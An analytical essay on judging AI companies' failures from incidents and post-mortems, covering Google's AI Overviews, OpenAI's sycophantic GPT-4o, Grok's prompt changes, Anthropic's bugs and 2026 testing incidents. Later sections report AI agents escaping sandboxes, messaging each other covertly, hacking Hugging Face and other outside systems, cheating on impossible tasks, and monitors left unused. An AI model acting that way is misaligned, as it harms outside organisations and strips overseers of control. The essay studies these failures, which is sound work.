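Google has published one figure resembling a failure rate, and it measures violations of Google's content policies. In its post about the odd answers of May 2024, Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million "unique queries" that displayed an overview had produced a violation. It described a violation as an overview containing information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so an ordinary factual mistake would not count. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found, and "unique queries" presumably means that a question counts once however many people ask it. Google said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays extracts from web pages, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

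Others have since measured errors in later versions of the product. The test that drew the most attention was run by Oumi, an AI startup, at the request of the New York Times. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. The article gives the number of searches as 4,326. But in the company's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) bases the later figure on the 1,609 questions that Oumi could assess. Oumi compared both models on the same questions in only 158 cases, and errors in those fell from 11% to 6%.

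Google objected that the benchmark, a set of factual questions written by OpenAI, contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This is a fair reply to the first objection but not to the second, because the corrected version uses the same kind of question.

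The difference between benchmark questions and real searches matters a good deal when converting an error rate into a number of failures. The Miami Herald article reports that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate seems to assume that every search displays an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview on 13.7% of them. Applying that share reduces the estimate to about 7 million an hour. This figure is also rough, because trending searches are not typical and the share isn't weighted by how many people make each search.

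Xu and colleagues also broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and checked them against the pages the overviews cited. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. Most of these were missing from the cited pages but could still be true. The pages contradicted only 2.7% of all claims.

In the latest test, which covers only health, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) submitted 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Of the overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made one. Among those that had also passed the general check, 28% made such a claim. The failure rate for one product in one week was therefore about 7% or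 22%, depending on the definition of failure.

| Source | What it examined | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Unique queries with an overview | A policy violation that Google found | Under 1 in 7 million |
| Webb, early 2026 | 1,609 factual questions | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | 98,020 claims | No clear support in the cited pages | 11.0% |
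| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | 2,065 overviews on health | A specific claim that physicians said to avoid | 22.2% |

The 2026 rates cannot be applied to May 2024, when Google used a different model. But if errors were nearly as common then, people looking for ridiculous answers were bound to find some, and a few dozen screenshots are weak evidence that Google had tested its product less carefully than a rival would have. Asking rival products the same questions at the same time would provide better evidence.

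The share of searches with an overview also changed while people were counting failures. Roytburg reported an estimate by BrightEdge, a marketing company, that it had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the numbers and said that BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of queries. If the drop was anywhere near that large, ridiculous answers would have become much rarer even if Google had fixed nothing.

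### Cancer clusters and Lucia de Berk

Public health officials have faced this problem for decades, because people who notice several cancers on one street reasonably ask why. Goodman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer Clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 investigations by state and federal agencies into 567 cancers of concern. The agencies confirmed an increase for 72 of these cancers (13%) and linked three of the 72 to a suspected exposure, with varying degrees of certainty. They found a clear cause in only one investigation.

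Chance probably accounts for many of the rest. A state with 1,000 towns and 20 kinds of cancer has 20,000 combinations, so an excess that would occur by chance only once in a thousand will turn up in about 20 of them. Residents also tend to draw the edge of a cluster around the cases they know about. Still, some of the unexplained clusters may have had causes that nobody could find, since there are few cases, people move away, and decades can pass between exposure and illness. An investigator of AI failures would have some advantages, because the delays are shorter and companies keep records of what they tested and when.

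The cases in a cancer cluster are usually not in doubt, but when medical misconduct is suspected, the suspicion can influence which events people count. The Royal Statistical Society's *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?* (2022) discusses this problem. One of its examples is Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was convicted of murdering patients and sentenced to life in prison in 2003. After a baby died unexpectedly in September 2001, the hospital searched its records for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. The people who decided which events were suspicious already suspected her, and they paid particular attention to her shifts. Doctors had originally attributed some of the deaths to natural causes.

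On one ward, de Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight "incidents" had happened during her shifts. Combining this with figures from two other wards, a statistician told the court that the chance of this coincidence was one in 342 million. Yet six patients had died on the first ward in the three years when de Berk worked there, compared with seven in the three years before. A court acquitted her in 2010. Statisticians who used corrected data, and allowed for ordinary variation in how many incidents nurses encounter, put the chance at about one in 25. The original figure was so extreme largely because "incident" had no fixed definition and the calculation ignored the overdispersion that this variation causes.

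A company under suspicion can be treated the same way. A reporter who looks for earlier Google failures after the hostile message will find some, and may include borderline outputs that would have passed as jokes from another company's chatbot. In the medical setting, one safeguard is to have people classify the events without knowing who was on duty. For AI products, a researcher could collect strange outputs from several companies over a fixed period, remove the company names, and ask judges which ones are failures.

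### When a cluster justifies an investigation

Some clusters do have a cause, and people have found it by taking a handful of cases seriously. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age. Arthur Herbst and colleagues identified the cause by comparing eight patients with 32 women who did not have the disease. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, and none of the other women's mothers had. If Herbst had dismissed the cluster as probable chance, doctors would have gone on prescribing the drug to pregnant women for longer.

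The Boston cases were also much better grounds for suspecting a common cause than Google's failures. The disease was so rare that eight cases were far more than expected, and all the patients had the same disease, so it made sense to look for one exposure. Embarrassing outputs from AI products are common, and Google's did not resemble one another. An organizational cause can produce unlike failures, but an observer who infers one from unlike failures can't point to their similarity, which is one of the best reasons to suspect a common cause.

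Even a weak cluster can justify an inquiry, though. Suppose one in five of the invented firms is careless and has a 20% chance of failure at each launch instead of 10%. A careless firm has three or more failures in 43% of years and a sound one in 12%, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.6. After a year with that many failures, the probability that a firm is careless rises from 20% to 47%. A newspaper that called every such firm careless would be wrong more than half the time. But if a few weeks of interviews and document review might prevent a serious failure, a 47% probability is more than enough reason to start.

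How much suspicion is enough to justify an inquiry depends on what the inquiry would cost and how bad the next failure could be. The case for an inquiry is stronger if the number of failures has passed a threshold set in advance, like those the US nuclear regulator sets for power plants. A specific suspicion to check also helps, for instance that one overworked group approved all the launches that failed. The investigators then need evidence beyond the failures that made them suspicious, because those failures would fit the suspicion whether or not it was right. They could count only the failures that occur after the inquiry begins, or find out whether the same group also approved the launches that went well.

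## What companies say about their own failures

Employees can usually learn far more about a failure than outsiders, because they have the logs, the test results and the messages about the launch. Engineers who run online services often write a post-mortem after an outage, explaining why it happened, and AI companies now publish similar accounts when a model misbehaves. A reader can check each account for what broke, which tests the company had run, whether anyone had a warning and, if so, why the launch went ahead. The reader can also look for what the company changed afterwards and what it left out. What broke is usually a proximate cause. Evidence of an organizational cause is more likely to come from information about warnings and the launch decision, which companies publish much less often.

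### Sundar Pichai's memo

In his post about Gemini's pictures, Raghavan blamed the tuning and promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in an email to staff on 27 February 2024, five days after the company suspended pictures of people. He promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR story reprinted by Michigan Public.

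The memo's plan to improve the way Google launches products suggests that Pichai thought the launch process was partly at fault, since a missing exception for historical prompts would not alone have required that change. By then, Gemini's text had also drawn complaints. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it replied that this was "difficult to say definitively".

However, Pichai's list covers almost every stage where a launch can go wrong, so it would have suited almost any failure. A chief executive also has good reason to promise a lot during a scandal, and five days is little time for an internal review. The memo would be much stronger evidence if Pichai had named a step that went wrong, such as a review that the image team skipped or a test result that nobody acted on.

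Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States less than three months later. Pichai gave no date for the new launch process and did not say whether it would apply to Search, so the answers about glue and rocks do not prove that the improvements never happened. If the new process already applied to Search by May, the old one cannot explain those answers.

### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering model

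In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In a short post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. The post did not mention any doubts before the launch. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account that followed on 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage (Willison, 2025).

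In its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores a model learns to increase during training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

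OpenAI also reported that the update did well on the company's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before the launch said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

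OpenAI's account describes both an evaluation gap and a warning that did not change the decision. OpenAI had little to gain by disclosing the warning, which makes this part of the account more credible than a claim that nobody could have known. But the testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI did not say that any of them had asked for a delay. It also did not say how often testers have such doubts, though it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Overruling the testers was reasonable if they had found every update slightly off, because their unease then carried little information, but it was a much worse mistake if they had complained only about this one.

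A habit of trusting good numbers over testers' doubts would be an organizational cause, since it could affect any launch. One launch cannot establish that OpenAI had this habit, but its remedies suggest the company thought so. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. These changes address the specific faults OpenAI had admitted, while Pichai's were general enough to fit any failure.

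Anyone who had read only OpenAI's April post would have thought the failure was purely technical. Google never followed Raghavan's post with a comparable public account of its launch decision, so its silence about warnings is almost no evidence of whether anyone at Google had one. Even OpenAI's longer post, which gives the day of each step in the release and the rollback, leaves out whether the company had a deadline and how a delay would have hurt it.

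### Changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had to explain three failures of its chatbot, Grok, within about five months in 2025. Grok answers questions on the social network X and follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the company. In February, users noticed an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin added that Musk wasn't involved, and that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt and point out the problem.

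In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder pointed out that this explanation resembled February's and reported that xAI would publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

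On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had "significantly improved", according to KnowTechie. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's fuller explanation, which was that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions that were active for 16 hours.

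Companies rarely mention culture when they explain a failure, but Babuschkin did. He described xAI's culture as healthy and attributed the failure to a newcomer who had not learned it yet. Each of the later accounts also gives a narrow cause, either an unnamed person who evaded a review or a single faulty update.

The accounts are better evidence of an organizational cause together than separately. In all three cases, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public before anyone at xAI stopped it. The May remedies should have made the July failure less likely, or at least shorter. The new checks may have covered direct edits to the prompt but not other software that could alter Grok's instructions, or the monitoring team may not have existed yet. Either way, xAI seems to have fixed the specific way the previous bad instruction got through.

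This inference is easier than the one about Google because Grok's failures resembled each other. It also assumes that xAI's explanations are true. If someone with authority had approved one of the changes, the cause would still be organizational, but it would be what managers wanted rather than weak controls. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without records of who made each change.

### Three bugs that looked like one decision

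Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, reports that three separate bugs had made the answers of its Claude models worse. Users had begun to complain in August, and some accused the company of lowering the quality on purpose. The suspicion was understandable, since the complaints concerned one company's models in one month, and serving a weaker model is an obvious way to cope with high demand. The company denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

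| Bug | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Hidden compiler error | 26 August | 4–12 September | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

The routing bug sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

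The compiler error had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for one type of chip, Google's TPU, occasionally dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second error, in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This error appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

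Anthropic's tests caught none of this in time. The company relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

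If this account is right, users mistook three faults for one decline and inferred a policy that did not exist. Someone who groups Google's failures of 2024 and infers a careless launch process could be making the same mistake. Even the number of faults was unclear for a while. Willison recorded that by 9 September Anthropic had reported a problem that affected two of its Opus models for 56.5 hours, and then separate bugs in Sonnet and Haiku.

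The bugs may still have had something in common. Weak evaluations probably prolonged all of them, though they did not create any. The hardware may be another common factor. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that readers of the post-mortem pointed to the difficulty of doing so. Two of the bugs arose on TPUs, within about a day of each other. The decision to support several kinds of hardware could therefore have been a common cause of those two, although it had a good purpose, since it gave Anthropic the capacity to serve more people.

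Users cannot check Anthropic's denial directly, but they can check some of its other claims. Anyone who saved an English answer with Thai characters in it from late August could compare the date and model with the published ones. Deliberate cost-cutting would be unlikely to produce Thai characters. So there is good reason to believe that the bugs existed, and somewhat less reason to believe that they explain every complaint. In response, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve real users.

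### Failures during tests

Several of the most serious accounts from 2026 concern models that caused trouble before release, during testing or internal use. These cases involve no launch to explain, so the corresponding question is why a test continued.

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on them. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that as early as late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity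 on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the evaluations resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

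This sequence resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what to look for.

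OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says that they "should have". Only the blog post's wording concedes a mistake. The company has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its slow response, so its explanation of the organizational causes was unfinished.

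OpenAI also invited two investigators from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from the research organization Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR attributed this to the difficulty of telling which tasks have a solution. But OpenAI's investigation found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI therefore had results that might have revealed the problem if someone had checked them for tasks that no model had solved.

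The investigators could say little about OpenAI as an organization. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and Redwood Research confirms that everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that its staff's worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions. OpenAI's account is still the only explanation of why the evaluation continued after 27 June.

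Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The four incidents shared a cause, unlike the apparent decline in 2025, which had three.

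The partner may not have been the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models found "various sandboxing misconfigurations", meaning faults in the isolated environments where models run. Models had made use of these faults, though without compromising outside systems. These near misses make it more likely that Anthropic had a general weakness in how it checked its test environments.

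In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added a more varied set of cases in four categories, including running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and reaching restricted data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders have little basis for deciding whether the categories share an organizational cause.

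*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the company thought each case had its own isolated fault, it could have repaired them one at a time. Instead, it treated web access as a condition that made several kinds of failure possible. This is only modest evidence of what its managers believed, because cutting access is also a sensible precaution for a company that does not yet know the cause.

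Anthropic has once explicitly drawn the same kind of inference about itself that critics draw about Google. In 2026 it discovered that conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models had run without filters against bioweapons information. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk. But it concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Its February report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic had better grounds for the inference than most outsiders, because it knew how the omission had happened and which other areas the same review had covered.

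### Missing tests and missing schedules

| Account | Test or safeguard that fell short | Earlier warning | Why the company went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2024 | Not specified | None mentioned | Not explained |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | No pre-launch test for sycophancy | Testers' unease | Good evaluations and user feedback |
| xAI, May 2025 | Someone bypassed the prompt review | A similar failure in February | The change was unauthorized |
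| Anthropic, September 2025 | Evaluations too insensitive | Users' complaints | Not explained |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitors not used on these evaluations | Observations in May, alert in June | Staff saw no need to stop |

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their tests or monitors had missed what mattered, and Google had the same problem with queries about rocks. Investigators can nearly always find evaluation gaps, so these are weak evidence about any one company. But some of the gaps are similar across companies. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests in 2025 focused on malicious users, and Google had similarly emphasized red-teaming, but the failures came in response to ordinary requests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards they give to released models, which Anthropic described as standard practice. Axios reports that Meta has also said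 that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

This suggests an industry-wide condition more than a defect peculiar to one firm. AI developers learn from the same research, hire from one another and face similar competition, so they may well test for, and overlook, the same things. Such a condition could have contributed to Google's failures, but if Google had more failures than a rival, it would not explain the difference. Reforming Google alone would also leave the condition in place at other companies.

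A more mundane explanation for the resemblance is that companies like to blame missing tests. They can sound candid without singling anyone out, and they can easily fix the problem by adding the test. It would be more embarrassing to admit that managers had ignored a result or that a competitor's launch had determined the release date. This makes OpenAI's disclosures about its testers in 2025 and its on-call staff in 2026 more valuable than another statement that the evaluations were too narrow.

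Schedules are the most obvious omission. Google's public post about the pictures, OpenAI's two posts about sycophancy and Anthropic's account of the three bugs do not mention a deadline, a rival's plans or a request for more time. Release pressure may have played no part in these failures, but a company that had rushed would also have little reason to say so, especially with lawsuits possible. Because the silence is nearly as likely in either case, it doesn't show that a company concealed a rushed release or that it took its time.

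Companies can fairly reply that nobody else could have written these accounts. Only Anthropic could see that 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, and users could not have separated the three bugs by comparing notes. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done, for cases like the four incidents. Critics without such records are guessing, and some of their guesses about Claude in 2025 were apparently wrong.

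The reply is strongest for proximate causes, where the evidence is technical and a company usually wants the right answer so that it can repair the fault. Even then, outsiders can help. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and staff found it only while assembling material for METR. OpenAI invited METR's team back twice after its first visit, and supplied more transcripts after the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete. An outside investigation of a launch decision would need similar access to schedules, test reports and internal messages, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

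## What insiders, leaked documents and lawsuits add

Schedules, test reports and internal messages sometimes become public through lawsuits or employees who talk to reporters. They can reveal what a list of failures can't, such as that a tester knew about a problem and asked for more time, and a manager refused. For Gemini's images of soldiers, a dated email could show whether anyone at Google had tried a historical prompt before the launch.

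Nobody appears to have published such an email about the pictures. But reporters have obtained comparable material about an earlier Google launch, and several plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests.

### Warnings before Bard

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to the public in March 2023. A month later, Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) used internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers to describe the weeks before the launch. Google had asked employees to try the chatbot, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

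The employees traced the hurry to December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" over OpenAI's new ChatGPT. They said the leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything Google called an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told a meeting that month that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories, and engineers still needed 100% on child safety. Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled members of her team who had judged Bard not ready.

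Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Gennai and her critics disagree about who made the decision, but agree that reviewers had raised risks before Google went ahead.

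The employees' account is better evidence about Google's launch decisions than anything the company published in 2024. It also predates the Gemini pictures and the glue-on-pizza answer, so hindsight about those failures cannot have influenced what the employees remembered. If the account is right, a rival's product led Google to accept a lower standard for its own, which is a fairly pure case of release pressure.

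However, it concerns one chatbot in early 2023. The lower standard could explain the failures of 2024 only if it lasted at least a year and reached the Search team. The most useful detail for explaining those failures comes from two employees, who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for certain sensitive subjects and some of Google Cloud's work. If that was still true in 2024, the image and search teams could both have launched without a review that might have caught their products' faults. This would be a plausible common cause, and Google's launch records could confirm or refute it.

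Some executives also defend early release as a way of testing. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). On this view, managers already knew what employees told them about Bard's unreliability and deliberately chose to launch it anyway. Releasing early is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and users know they are trying an experiment. It is harder to defend for AI Overviews, which Google showed to everyone who used its search engine in the United States.

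### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 and later had to explain the model's flattery. In July, the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. Its sources were three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to the reprint in the Sun Journal. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

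OpenAI's safety testing took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A representative of the preparedness team, which tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed". Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesperson conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

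Both statements could be true if the team ran every planned test in less time than it wanted. The shorter schedule would matter most if testers dropped tests, had no time to follow up odd results, or could no longer change the decision. The party invitations are weak evidence that managers regarded the launch as settled, since careful companies also fix dates and book rooms in advance. It would help to know whether OpenAI had ever postponed a launch because of a test result.

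In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for evaluations that had once taken months, citing eight people familiar with the process. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. If so, the number of days is weak evidence of how thorough the tests were. Still, a similar complaint about later models makes it somewhat more likely that the time pressure at the company was lasting.

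### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch from later that year to 13 May. They also allege that, "according to reports", the new date cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. In the original complaint, they said the earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

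The Raines also allege that safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming and that Altman personally overruled them. If proven, this would be close to the refused request for delay that had a likelihood ratio of 8 in the invented example. But a complaint states what plaintiffs hope to prove, and this passage gives no source for the refusal.

Some of the other evidence comes from newspapers. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) points out that an unnamed employee's remark that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" first appeared in the Washington Post. The lawsuit is therefore not independent evidence of the party. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same remark and the one-week claim, and its introduction states the claim as fact, without the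 words "according to reports". The group's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains nearly the same passage.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but that they share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. Someone counting lawsuits could easily mistake a handful of sources for dozens.

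Even if OpenAI did rush the tests, this may have had little to do with Adam's death. The Post's story was about a testing protocol for catastrophic harms, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. More weeks of those tests would probably not have shown how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager over several months.

The Raines have better evidence of an evaluation gap. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but the test apparently used single prompts. When OpenAI tested it on longer conversations for a report published with GPT-5, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Single-prompt tests could have missed this problem even if OpenAI had run them for a year. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, four months after the launch, so OpenAI had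 time after the rush to test longer conversations.

The family alleges that the rushed schedule forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules for the model's behavior. They also allege that OpenAI intentionally dropped an earlier rule requiring the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, because it wanted people to use ChatGPT more. Both allegations may be partly true, but they point to different causes. A later launch date might have fixed the contradictions, but it would not have changed a deliberate policy.

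In a filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Particle News, it cited more than 100 crisis prompts, alleged misuse of the product, pre-existing risk factors, and Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content that others provide. OpenAI could win on any of these grounds even if it had rushed its tests, so a verdict in its favor would not show whether it had tested carefully, and neither would a settlement.

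The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the combined proceedings. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. The order was procedural and made no finding about testing. The lawyers who requested the grouping expected terabytes of electronic records and depositions of company witnesses. The records could eventually include the launch reviews and whatever safety staff wrote to Altman.

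### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the intrusion into Hugging Face and other incidents during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the intrusion "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To show that the intrusion was not isolated, Bonta listed unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites, foreign government health records and OpenAI's own infrastructure. Critics of Google use similar reasoning when they infer an organizational cause from several incidents, though the incidents in Bonta's complaint all involved AI agents escaping their limits.

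Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company has little reason to exaggerate such a number, so the true total is unlikely to be lower. But calculating a failure rate would also require the number of test runs and a definition of losing control. The figures are more useful as a warning about company accounts because, if the allegation is right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents it knew about.

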